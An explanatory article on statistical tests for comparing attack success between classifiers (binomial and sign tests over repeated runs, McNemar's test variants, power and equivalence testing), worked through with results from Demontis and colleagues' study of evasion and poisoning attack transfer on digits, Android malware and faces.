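# Significance tests for comparing attack success between classifiers: binomial tests, permutation tests and multiple comparisons

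## What is compared, and what a significance test asks

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately tampers with its inputs or training data. Researchers usually measure it by attacking a model and counting its mistakes. Many of their conclusions are comparisons, for example that one classifier is easier to attack than another because it made more mistakes. These counts depend partly on chance, since a different sample of test images, training set or random starting point would have changed the numbers and sometimes reversed the comparison. A significance test is the standard way to judge whether a difference is larger than chance would readily produce. Studies of attacks often use the binomial test, which is based on how often one model does worse than the other, and the permutation test, which rearranges the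 observed results to show how large a difference chance alone would give.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) compared weakly and strongly regularised classifiers in this way, using binomial tests over ten repetitions, in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, a paper for the 2019 USENIX Security Symposium. One of their tasks, telling handwritten 8s from handwritten 9s, is small enough to use for explaining the terms.

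### Attacks and attack error

Each digit is an image of 784 pixels, with brightness scaled to between 0 and 1. A learning algorithm takes a set of these images with their correct labels and produces a classifier, a function that assigns any new image to one of the two classes.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the image given to a trained classifier without changing the classifier itself. Demontis and colleagues attacked several classifiers, including a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that each put an image through a chain of yes-or-no checks on single pixels. In one tree, a check labelled the image an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and a 9 otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, about seven steps on the original scale of 0 to 255. A person would not have noticed the change, but it made the tree get the digit wrong.

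In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts earlier, adding harmful points to the training data so that the learning algorithm produces a worse classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes poisoning that harms a few chosen inputs from "availability" poisoning, which degrades the model on all inputs. Demontis and colleagues studied availability poisoning, in which the test images stay clean but the classifier makes more mistakes on them.

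Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the target, the model under attack, and computes the attack directly on it. Few real attackers have that much access, but the main reason to study white-box attacks, given by Vassilev and colleagues, is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. An attacker without access can use a transfer attack, which means training a surrogate, a stand-in model built from similar data, computing the attack on it, and then using the result on the target. The altered pixel in the random forest came from a transfer attack, because the attack method needs gradients, which a forest doesn't have, and so had to be run on another model. Transfer attacks also work outside the laboratory. Researchers got past the company Proofpoint's commercial e-mail filter with a surrogate they had trained themselves.

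The quantity to compare is the attack error, the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong while under attack. If an attacker alters 1,000 test digits and the classifier mislabels 370 of them, its attack error is 37%. For attacks that aim at misclassification, this serves as the attack success rate. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) uses a slightly different definition. It defines the success rate as one minus robust accuracy, and its formula for robust accuracy counts the inputs on which the classifier's answer stays the same. A digit that the classifier mislabels in the same way before and after the attack therefore adds to the attack error but not to this success rate. The difference between the two measures is small for accurate classifiers. A surrogate's transfer rate is the average attack error that its attacks cause across a set of targets.

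An attack error means little without the attacker's budget, because almost any classifier fails if the budget is large enough. The budget, usually written ε, is the greatest distance the attacker may move an input or, in poisoning, the fraction of training points the attacker may add. Two attack errors are comparable only at the same budget.

### Model complexity and input gradients

Demontis and colleagues define a model's complexity as its capacity to fit the training data, and they control it mainly through regularisation, a penalty during training that discourages large parameter values. In a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary, raising the setting C weakens this penalty; their high-complexity SVM had C = 100 and their low-complexity one C = 0.01. The two can be expected to differ in vulnerability because weakly regularised models tend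 to have larger input gradients. The input gradient is the rate at which the model's loss (a score of how wrong its answer is) changes as the pixels change. If the attacker may move the image by a distance of at most ε, and the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the largest increase the attacker can cause is Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓℓ‖, where ‖∇ₓℓ‖ is the size of the gradient. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, a talk by Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), gave gradient sizes of 0.16 and 0.08 for a high- and a low-complexity SVM with curved boundaries. By the formula, the same ε would raise the loss of the high-complexity model twice as much. The argument works only within one classifier family, meaning models produced by the same learning algorithm. Gradient sizes for an SVM and a neural network are not on a common scale, and the model with the largest gradients in their digit experiment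 was not the most vulnerable one.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and errors

Suppose an analyst attacks model A on 100 digits and model B on another 100, and finds attack errors of 60% and 50%. The null hypothesis is that the two models would have the same attack error over the whole population of digits. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, which here means a gap of ten points or more in either direction. If both true attack errors are 55%, the gap between two such samples has a standard error (the typical size of its chance fluctuation) of √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.07, or seven points. Ten points is 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone produces a gap at least that large about 16% of the time, so p ≈ 0.16. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when p is at or below 0.05, so they would not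 reject it on these data.

Wasserstein and Lazar stress in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, published for the American Statistical Association, that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true and does not measure the size of an effect. A p-value of 0.16 does not mean there is a 16% chance that A and B are equally vulnerable. With 10,000 digits per model, the same ten-point gap would give a tiny p-value.

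Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis. The calculation above also assumes that the 100 digits are independent draws from the population, and that the analyst did not pick this pair of models because the gap looked large. A small p-value indicates that the data fit the full set of assumptions badly, but it does not identify which assumption is responsible.

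The p-value of 0.16 is two-sided, because it counts gaps in either direction. A one-sided test counts only the gaps in which A does worse, which halves the p-value to about 0.08. That is legitimate if the analyst fixed the direction before seeing the data and has no interest in the opposite result. The gradient argument is a weak reason to use a one-sided test, because its prediction that the weakly regularised model will do worse can fail. Zimmer and Karame trained an image classifier at different learning rates (the size of the steps taken in training), where a higher rate acts as a form of regularisation and gives a smoother model. At a rate of 0.1, the classifier withstood practically none of their transfer attacks and 26% of their query-based attacks, in which the attacker probes the target repeatedly and observes its answers. At 0.0001, the less regularised classifier withstood 48%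 of the transfer attacks but only 13% of the query-based ones. Lowering weight decay, a more direct form of regularisation, also improved resistance to transfer attacks. Given these results, a two-sided test is the safer default, and Demontis and colleagues used one.

A test makes a Type I error if it rejects the null hypothesis when the models are equally vulnerable, and a Type II error if it fails to reject it when they differ. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the usual conventions as a 5% risk of a Type I error and a 20% risk of a Type II error. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference, which is one minus the Type II risk, so the conventional target is 80%. Power grows with the size of the true difference and the amount of data. It falls when the analyst requires a smaller p-value to reject the null hypothesis,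 so for a fixed sample, lowering the risk of a Type I error raises the risk of a Type II error.

If the true attack errors in the two-model example are 60% and 50%, a two-sided test with 100 digits per model has a power of about 30%, well short of the target. Reaching 80% takes about 385 digits per model. A large p-value is therefore inconclusive. Gan notes that a failure to reject the null hypothesis may mean that it is true or that the study was too small to show it false, and that the statistics alone are not enough to determine which.

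### Paired and unpaired data

Collecting more data raises power, but comparing the models on the same inputs often does so with less effort. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains this with exams. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in question difficulty can't explain the gap, so the same ten points are stronger evidence of a difference in ability.

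Now let A and B face the same 100 digits. Both fail on 45 of them, A alone fails on 15, B alone fails on 5, and both get the remaining 35 right. The attack errors are still 60% and 50%. But the 80 digits on which the models agree no longer add noise to the comparison, and the standard error of the gap falls from 7 points to about 4.4. The ten-point gap is now 2.3 standard errors wide, past the 1.96 that corresponds to p = 0.05. The general rule is

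Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance is positive when the two models tend to fail on the same inputs. If their failures were unrelated, the last term would vanish and pairing would gain nothing.

In practice, the same inputs tend to be hard for different models. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems for language models. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05, while a paired one typically needs about 8.

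An analyst can pair the results of attack experiments by input or by run, and the right choice depends on what they want to claim. Attacks on two models can start from the same digit, even if a white-box attacker then alters it differently for each model. Two learning algorithms can also train on the same data in each run, where a run repeats the whole experiment with a new data split, new training and a new attack.

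### Three levels of claim

The claim "model A is easier to attack than model B" can be about two trained models, two training procedures or two classifier families. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses two products to explain the difference between a trained model and a training procedure. A company that sells an instrument for sorting blood cells, with a trained classifier built in, wants to know how good that particular classifier is. A company that sells e-mail software with a junk filter that keeps learning from each user is selling a learning algorithm, so it wants to know how good the resulting classifiers usually are.

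The narrowest claim about attack success compares two trained models, such as two SVMs with fixed parameters. The main source of chance is then which digits the attacker tries, so the experiment has to repeat the attack on many inputs. A thousand attacked digits may well be enough to show that one of these two SVMs is more vulnerable.

A broader claim is about training procedures, for example that training a linear SVM with C = 100 tends to produce more vulnerable models than training it with C = 0.01. Dietterich lists four sources of random variation that can mislead such a comparison: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the learning algorithm (such as a neural network's random starting weights) and mislabelled test points. A large test set deals with the test data and the labels, but measuring the other two requires running the learning algorithm several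 times. Attacking ten thousand digits on one pair of trained SVMs still covers only one training run for each value of C.

A claim about classifier families, such as that linear SVMs are easier to attack than neural networks, is broader still. A family contains every model that its learning algorithm can produce, under any setting. More runs at C = 100 give a more precise answer only for C = 100, so the experiment has to include several settings as well as several runs. A claim that weakly regularised models are easier to attack, whatever the learning algorithm, also requires testing several families. If either claim is meant to hold beyond handwritten digits, the experiment has to include several datasets. Dietterich thought the question of which algorithm will do better on new kinds of data was perhaps the most fundamental and difficult in machine learning. He also noted that researchers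 who answered it by counting wins across datasets were ignoring the uncertainty in each win.

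## The binomial test over repeated runs

A claim about training procedures needs repeated runs, and Demontis and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. In every run they compared a weakly and a strongly regularised model of each classifier family, then applied a binomial test to the number of runs in which one of the two did worse. This test is simple enough to do by hand and assumes very little about how attack errors vary, but it ignores the size of the differences. With ten runs, it reliably detects only very consistent differences.

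### Datasets, model pairs and null hypotheses

The evasion experiments used two datasets, MNIST and DREBIN. For the handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST, each run used 5,900 images to train the targets, another 5,900 to train the surrogates and 1,000 to attack. The budget ε limited the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image. DREBIN contains about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app is a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. The attacker could add up to ε features but not remove any, since removing one might break the malware. The attack error on DREBIN is the share of 1,000 malicious apps that pass as legitimate when the detector is set so that it wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate apps.

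The poisoning experiments were smaller. On the digits, each run had 500 clean training images, 1,000 images for computing the attack and 1,000 for testing. The attacker could add up to 125 points, or 20% of the enlarged training set. The poisoning experiments also used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of photographs of famous people. The classifier had to tell the most photographed person (530 images) from five others (758 images), with 300 images each for training, computing the attack and testing.

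The five classifier families were linear SVMs, SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and neural networks with two hidden layers. The RBF kernel allows curved boundaries. Logistic regression and ridge classifiers are linear but minimise different losses from the linear SVM. Demontis and colleagues chose settings that gave the two models in each pair similar accuracy on clean data. The table lists the high-complexity setting first. Regularisation gets stronger as α or weight decay increases and weaker as C increases.

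| Family and setting | Evasion, digits | Evasion, DREBIN | Poisoning, digits | Poisoning, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, C | 100 / 0.01 | 100 / 0.01 | 100 / 0.01 | 100 / 0.01 |
| Logistic, C | 10 / 1 | 10 / 1 | 10 / 0.01 | 10 / 0.1 |
| Ridge, α | 1 / 10 | 1 / 10 | 10 / 100 | 1 / 100 |
| RBF SVM, C | 100 / 1 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 1 | 1,000 / 10 |
| Neural network, weight decay | 0 / 0.01 | 0 / 0.005 | none | none |

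"High" and "low" complexity are relative to each experiment. A ridge classifier with α = 10 is the low-complexity model in the evasion experiment on digits but the high-complexity one in the poisoning experiment on the same digits, so each p-value applies only to one particular pair of settings. The neural networks have no poisoning entries because computing this kind of poisoning attack against them was still an open problem.

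Demontis and colleagues tested two null hypotheses for each pair. For white-box attacks, the null hypothesis was that the high- and low-complexity targets have the same distribution of attack errors. They expected the high-complexity target to do worse because its input gradients are larger. For transfer attacks, the null hypothesis was that the high- and low-complexity surrogates have the same distribution of transfer rates. They expected the low-complexity surrogate to produce stronger attacks, at least for evasion, because its loss varies less across training sets. They averaged each surrogate's transfer rate over 12 targets in the evasion experiments and 13 in the poisoning experiments.

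That makes 36 tests, for which the paper states no correction for multiple comparisons. These are the two-sided p-values:

| Attack and dataset | Budget | Linear SVM | Logistic | Ridge | RBF SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, digits, white-box | ε = 1 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Evasion, digits, transfer | ε = 1 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
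| Evasion, DREBIN, white-box | ε = 5 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Evasion, DREBIN, transfer | ε = 30 | <0.01 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.02 |
| Poisoning, digits, white-box | 5% | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.02 | <0.01 | none |
| Poisoning, digits, transfer | 20% | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | none |
| Poisoning, LFW, white-box | 5% | <0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | <0.01 | none |
| Poisoning, LFW, transfer | 20% | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.11 | none |

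### From wins to a p-value

Take the white-box attack on one pair of models. In each run, note which model has the larger attack error, and let W be the number of runs in which it is the high-complexity one. If regularisation makes no difference, either model is equally likely to come out worse, so each run is like the toss of a fair coin. W then follows the binomial distribution with ten trials and probability 1/2:

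P(W = k) = C(10, k) / 2¹⁰,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of ten. Ten wins have a probability of 1/1,024, nine wins 10/1,024 and eight wins 45/1,024.

Suppose W = 9. Nine or more wins have a combined probability of 11/1,024. The two-sided p-value is twice that, 22/1,024 or about 0.021. In general,

p = 2 · P(X ≥ max(W, 10 − W)), with X ~ Binomial(10, 1/2),

and p = 1 if the runs split evenly. Statisticians call this the sign test, because the only thing it uses from each run is the sign of the difference. For transfer attacks the calculation is the same, with transfer rates in place of attack errors.

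Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, discussed the test as a way to compare two algorithms over many datasets, with one win or loss per dataset. It has the advantage of not assuming that differences are normally distributed or comparable across datasets. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, applies a two-sided sign test across training seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) to check whether changes in score are as often positive as negative. The study also points out that 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent training runs. Similarly, attacking 1,000 digits in a run makes its attack error more precise, but the run still yields only one win or loss.

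The coin-toss argument needs independent runs, which is doubtful when all ten draw on the same pool of images. It also needs the two models to be equally likely to do worse in a given run. The test examines this condition, but the paper's null hypothesis does not guarantee it. Suppose the errors of models A and B in a run are 10% and 20%, 20% and 30%, or 30% and 10%, each with probability one third. Both models have the same distribution of errors, but B does worse in two runs out of three. Such a pattern is contrived, so the distinction probably matters little in practice.

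The sign test counts how many runs each classifier wins, so it can favor the one with the higher average error. If A's error is one point higher than B's in nine of ten runs and 20 points lower in the tenth, A has the lower average error, but the test favors B with p = 0.021.

### Reading the table as win counts

With ten runs and no ties, only six p-values are possible, so the win counts can be worked out from the p-values even though Demontis and colleagues did not publish them. The last column below is inferred this way. The intervals, also calculated here from the counts alone, give the range of win probabilities compatible with each split.

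| Split of ten runs | Two-sided p-value | 95% interval for the win probability | Entries it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0.002 | 0.69 to 1.00 | 27 entries of "<0.01" |
| 9–1 | 0.021 | 0.55 to 1.00 | 4 entries of 0.02 |
| 8–2 | 0.109 | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.10 and 0.11 |
| 7–3 | 0.344 | 0.35 to 0.93 | none |
| 6–4 | 0.754 | 0.26 to 0.88 | 2 entries of 0.75 |
| 5–5 | 1.000 | 0.19 to 0.81 | none |

So in 27 of the 36 comparisons, the same model probably came out ahead in every run, which is stronger evidence than "<0.01" suggests. The possible p-values are also widely spaced. On the faces, the white-box entry is 0.02 for ridge classifiers and 0.10 for logistic ones, so a difference of one run out of ten puts them on opposite sides of the 0.05 line. The gaps in average error were similar too: 40% against 32% for the ridge pair, and 37% against 31% for the logistic pair. These two entries therefore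 do not show that regularisation matters for ridge classifiers but not for logistic ones.

An 8–2 split has an exact p-value of 0.109, so the entries 0.10 and 0.11 could both come from such a split if the first was truncated to two decimals and the second rounded. The remaining entry, 0.21 for logistic surrogates on the faces, doesn't match any split of ten runs.

### Ties

The most likely explanation of the 0.21 is ties. A run in which both models have the same error is neither a win nor a loss, and the usual practice is to drop it and apply the test to the runs that remain. Five wins in six runs give

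p = 2 · (6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 14/64 ≈ 0.219,

which becomes 0.21 when cut off after two decimals. No other split of ten or fewer runs comes as close. The entry therefore suggests five wins, one loss and four ties, although this remains an inference. It is also a slightly odd one. Each transfer rate on the faces averages 13 targets over 300 test images, so exact ties in four runs out of ten would be surprising. They would be less so if the researchers rounded the rates before comparing them.

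Dropping ties leaves a valid test, because under the null hypothesis the untied runs still behave like fair coin tosses. But it shrinks the sample and so reduces the test's power. The smallest attainable p-value with m untied runs is 2/2ᵐ, which is 0.031 for six runs and 0.0625 for five, so no result can reach 0.05 with fewer than six untied runs. An entry below 0.01 needs at least eight untied runs, all going the same way, so some of the 27 entries could include one or two ties. An entry of 0.02 could be seven wins and three ties, since 2/2⁷ = 0.016 rounds to 0.02.

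Demšar objects to dropping ties because they support the null hypothesis, and proposes splitting them evenly between the two sides. Five wins, one loss and four ties then count as seven wins out of ten, and the p-value rises from 0.219 to 0.344. This is sensible, but the result no longer follows the binomial distribution. An even split lacks the chance variation of four real coin tosses, so the test becomes stricter than its stated level. As a simple compromise, *Probe with Participation Trophies* leaves ties out of the test but reports how many there were. A reader can then see that two models tied in four runs out of ten, which the p-value alone does not show.

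Ties become common when the attack is too strong. On the digits at ε = 5, all ten white-box targets had an average attack error of 100%, rounded to the nearest percentage point, so almost no run could have distinguished the models. At ε = 1, the budget in the table, their errors ranged from 10% to 100%. The budget can also determine the outcome in less extreme cases. With 5% poisoning on the digits, the ridge pair had errors of 15% and 12%, with a p-value of 0.02. With 20% poisoning, both models had an error of 32%. Demontis and colleagues reported no test at 20%, and the result at 5% does not apply there.

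### The size of the difference

At ε = 1, white-box attacks on the digits produced an average attack error of 96% in the high-complexity linear SVM and 19% in the low-complexity one. For the RBF SVMs, the errors were 17% and 10%. Both comparisons have the entry "<0.01" because the same model did worse in every run, or nearly every run. Smaller gaps have the same entry, such as the one between the two ridge surrogates in the poisoning experiment on the digits, which had transfer rates of 15% and 17%.

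With ten runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.002. Ten wins give that value whether the margin in each run is one point or 77. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) reports the same minimum from comparing an image recogniser with its rivals over ten seeds, and notes that the test could not separate "clearly better" from "overwhelmingly better".

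What the test does measure is consistency, which depends on the size of the gap relative to its variation between runs. If the difference between the two models has mean μ and standard deviation σ over the runs, and is roughly normal, the probability that the high-complexity model does worse in a given run is

q = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A gap of two points with a standard deviation of one point gives q = 0.98. A gap of ten points with a standard deviation of 20 gives only q = 0.69. The two-point gap is far easier to detect, although a defender would care more about the ten-point one.

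Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, make this win probability the main quantity to estimate. They call a result significant if the probability is reliably above 0.5 and meaningful if it is large enough to matter, and they suggest 0.75 as the threshold for a meaningful result. The threshold corrects one weakness of the p-value, since with enough runs even a win probability of 0.51 becomes significant. But the win probability, like the sign test, ignores the size of the gap. A study has to report the errors themselves to show how much regularisation helps. Demontis and colleagues report these errors, and their p-values are best read alongside them.

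After ten wins in ten runs, the lower limit of the 95% interval for the win probability is the value q at which ten straight wins would have a 2.5% chance. Solving q¹⁰ = 0.025 gives q = 0.69. The data therefore rule out a win probability of 0.5, but not one of 0.7, at which the other model would still do better in three runs out of ten. Raising the lower limit above the threshold of 0.75 would take 13 straight wins. The percentile bootstrap, which Bouthillier and colleagues used for their intervals, is unsuitable here because it redraws the observed runs at random. When all ten are wins, every redraw is also ten wins, so the interval shrinks to the single value 1.

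### The direction of the difference

A two-sided p-value is the same for ten wins and for ten losses. That matters for one row of the table, the transfer of poisoning attacks on the digits at 20%, where all four entries are below 0.01. The average transfer rates behind them point in different directions:

| Surrogate family | High-complexity surrogate | Low-complexity surrogate | Better surrogate |
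|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 11% | 6% | High |
| RBF SVM | 13% | 10% | High |
| Logistic | 13% | 17% | Low |
| Ridge | 15% | 17% | Low |

Two of the results in the row support the claim that low-complexity surrogates transfer better, and two go against it. All four are equally significant, so a reader who sees only the p-values could mistake them for four confirmations. Demontis and colleagues point out the split and conclude that a good surrogate for poisoning generally has regularisation similar to the target's. They still recommend low-complexity surrogates for evasion, where the average transfer rates favour the low-complexity model in all ten comparisons of surrogates.

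A one-sided test in the predicted direction would have separated the two groups, with p = 0.001 for logistic and ridge and p = 1 for the SVMs, but it would have hidden how strongly the SVM results contradict the prediction. Publishing the win counts, as 10–0 or 0–10, shows both the direction and the strength of the result and takes no more space than a p-value. The white-box rows need less care because the high-complexity model had the larger average error in all 18 comparisons.

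### Power with ten runs

A ten-run test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis only when nine or ten runs go the same way, because the possible p-values jump from 0.021 to 0.109. If the two models are equally vulnerable, this happens with probability 22/1,024, so the actual Type I error rate is 2.1%, less than half the nominal 5%. Demšar's table gives the same threshold of nine wins out of ten but is too lenient for smaller samples. It lists five wins out of five as significant at 0.05, although the exact two-sided p-value is 0.0625.

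A strict threshold means low power. If the high-complexity model does worse in a run with probability q, the power is the chance of a split of at least 9–1, almost all of which comes from

10 · q⁹ · (1 − q) + q¹⁰.

The test's power is about 15% for q = 0.7, 38% for q = 0.8 and 74% for q = 0.9. Even if a model does worse in nine runs out of ten on average, the test falls short of the conventional target of 80% power. It needs 20 runs to reach that target if q = 0.8 and about 50 if q = 0.7.

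If more runs are impractical, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and sums the ranks in each direction. Suppose a model does worse in eight runs out of ten, and the two exceptions are the two smallest differences. The ranks of the exceptions add up to 1 + 2 = 3. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of signs, five give a sum of 3 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 10/1,024, or about 0.01, compared with 0.109 for the sign test. This extra power requires the assumption that the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. If all ten runs go the same way, both tests give a p-value of 0.002.

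Larger test sets also reduce σ and so raise q, but they don't reduce the variation that comes from training on different data. In five case studies by Bouthillier and colleagues, the choice of data was the largest source of variation in performance, and a network's random starting weights usually contributed less than half as much variance. Demontis and colleagues redrew the data in each run, so their runs included this largest source.

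### Why the face results do not show equality

The four transfer tests on the faces gave p-values of 0.75, 0.21, 0.75 and 0.11. Demontis and colleagues report no significant distinction, "probably due to the reduced size of the training sets used". The results therefore do not show that regularising the surrogate makes no difference there.

The data are compatible with equality but also with large differences, since a 6–4 split is consistent with any win probability from 0.26 to 0.88. A surrogate with a true win probability of 0.8 would still win six or fewer of ten runs in about 12% of experiments. The p-value of 0.11 for the RBF SVMs probably corresponds to eight wins out of ten, which is weak evidence for a difference.

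The explanation about training sets is plausible but incomplete. The poisoning runs on the digits used only 500 training images, not many more than the 300 faces, yet all four families gave entries below 0.01. The gaps in average transfer rate were also smaller on the faces, at 25% against 26% for the linear SVMs, 35% against 38% for logistic, 34% against 34% for ridge and 29% against 28% for the RBF SVMs. The face runs also had 300 test images instead of 1,000, and a single error rate near 30% has a standard error of about 2.6 points on 300 images. Pairing the models and averaging over 13 targets reduce this noise, but a gap of one point could still easily go undetected.

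*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) shows how such a result can change with more data. It compared a training method with four baselines using the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two unpaired groups. The test found no significant difference with five seeds, but with fifteen it rejected the null hypothesis against every baseline (p < 0.002). A subsequent simulation of the experiment assumed that the baselines' worst-case results were 1.5 times as large as the method's. The test would have detected this difference with a probability of 0.33 for five seeds, 0.69 for ten and 0.84 for fifteen.

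To support a claim of equality, the analyst has to reverse the hypotheses. Knopov and Shvai (2026) describe the standard method in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. Before the experiment, the analyst fixes a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ in either direction. The analyst rejects it and declares the methods equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. Noisy data widen this interval, so failing to detect a difference in a noisy experiment no longer counts as proof of equality.

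An equivalence test usually needs more runs than researchers expect. An earlier study by Knopov compared two ways of training a model, with two runs each. The results differed by less than 0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33. Knopov and Shvai calculated that two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence, and that an 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

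The same logic applies to win counts. Suppose we borrow the threshold of Bouthillier and colleagues and treat two models as practically equal if the win probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. The strongest evidence for equality that ten runs can give is a 5–5 split. But if the true win probability were 0.75, five or fewer wins would occur 7.8% of the time, above the usual 5%, so ten runs cannot establish equality by this standard. Fourteen runs can, but only if they split exactly 7–7, which happens in about one experiment in five even when the models are equal. With the errors from each run, an analyst could instead set a margin in percentage points and make better use of the data. The averages that Demontis and colleagues published are not enough for that, so whether regularising the surrogate matters on the faces remains open.

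## The binomial test over individual attacked inputs

Comparing two particular trained models doesn't require repeated runs. An analyst can attack both models on the same inputs and count each input on which only one model fails as a loss for that model. The binomial test then applies to these losses as it does to runs. This is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. With a thousand inputs it can detect differences of a few percentage points, although the result may not extend to retrained versions of the same models.

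### Which inputs count

Suppose an analyst attacks models A and B on the same 1,000 digits, with these invented results:

| | B wrong | B right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 240 | b = 60 | 300 |
| A right | c = 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 275 | 725 | 1,000 |

The attack errors are 30.0% for A and 27.5% for B. The 240 digits that both models get wrong raise the two errors equally, and the 665 that both get right raise neither. The difference therefore depends only on the other two cells:

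(240 + b)/n − (240 + c)/n = (b − c)/n = 25/1,000, or 2.5 points.

Statisticians call the 95 digits in cells b and c discordant pairs and the remaining 905 concordant pairs.

The null hypothesis is that A and B have the same attack error over the whole population of digits. If so, each of the 95 discordant digits is as likely to fall in b as in c, like the toss of a fair coin.

### Four versions of the p-value

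The exact version of McNemar's test is the sign test applied to b and c:

p = 2 · P(X ≥ max(b, c)), with X ~ Binomial(b + c, 1/2),

and p = 1 if b = c. For 60 against 35, this gives p = 0.0134.

The classic version avoids summing binomial probabilities. If the null hypothesis is true, b − c has a mean of zero and, for a given number of discordant pairs, a variance of b + c. The statistic

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

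is therefore the squared number of standard errors between the observed difference and zero. The analyst compares it with the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Here χ² = 625/95 = 6.58 and p = 0.0103.

A year after McNemar's paper, Allen Edwards proposed a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring it: χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c). The chi-squared distribution is continuous but counts are whole numbers, and the correction brings the result closer to the exact test. In the example, χ² falls to 6.06 and p rises to 0.0138.

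The mid-p version starts from the exact p-value but counts only half the probability of the observed split in each tail. For unequal b and c, this amounts to

mid-p = exact p − P(X = b).

A split of exactly 60 to 35 has probability 0.0030, so the mid-p value is 0.0103. The factor on P(X = b) is easy to get wrong. For example, the formula in the appendix of *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* doubles the tail, then subtracts half of P(X = b) instead of all of it, which gives a value halfway between the exact p and the true mid-p.

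All four versions agree well enough for 95 discordant pairs, but they can lead to different decisions when there are few. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children tested for overreactive airways before and after a stem-cell transplant. Seven children had them only afterwards and one only before.

| Version | 60 against 35 | 7 against 1 |
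|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0134 | 0.070 |
| Chi-squared, corrected | 0.0138 | 0.077 |
| Chi-squared, uncorrected | 0.0103 | 0.034 |
| Mid-p | 0.0103 | 0.039 |

### How conservative the exact test is

A test is conservative if its actual Type I error rate is below the nominal one. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the actual rate at a nominal level of 5% for 9,595 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 pairs), error rate and strength of association between the paired outcomes. They listed every possible outcome, so their results contain no simulation noise. The last column of the table gives the average number of pairs needed for 80% power when the true difference is 15 points.

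| Version | Mean Type I error | Highest Type I error | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.67% | 113 |
| Chi-squared, corrected | 1.9% | 3.57% | 114 |
| Chi-squared, uncorrected | 4.3% | 5.37% | 103 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 104 |

The exact test needs about 10% more data than the mid-p test for the same power. Fagerland and colleagues recommend against using the exact test or the corrected chi-squared test in any situation. They recommend the mid-p test, or the uncorrected chi-squared test if analysts can accept small but frequent violations of the 5% level. The uncorrected test's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, though never by more than 0.37 percentage points.

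As Fagerland and colleagues point out, the averages overstate the problem somewhat, because many of the combinations have error rates near 0% or 100%, where discordant pairs are rare. Their study also covers at most 100 pairs. The choice of test hardly matters with thousands of inputs and hundreds of disagreements, but it does matter with about 100 inputs, which is the size of many attack experiments.

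The main argument for the exact test is that its Type I error can never exceed the nominal level, which the mid-p test doesn't guarantee. When all discordant pairs favour the same model, the mid-p value is half the exact one, so the mid-p test can reject at the 5% level with five discordant pairs, while the exact test needs six. Among experiments with exactly five, the mid-p test would reject a true null hypothesis 6.25% of the time. Its overall rate stays below 5% in the published calculations because it rejects a true null less often at other numbers of discordant pairs.

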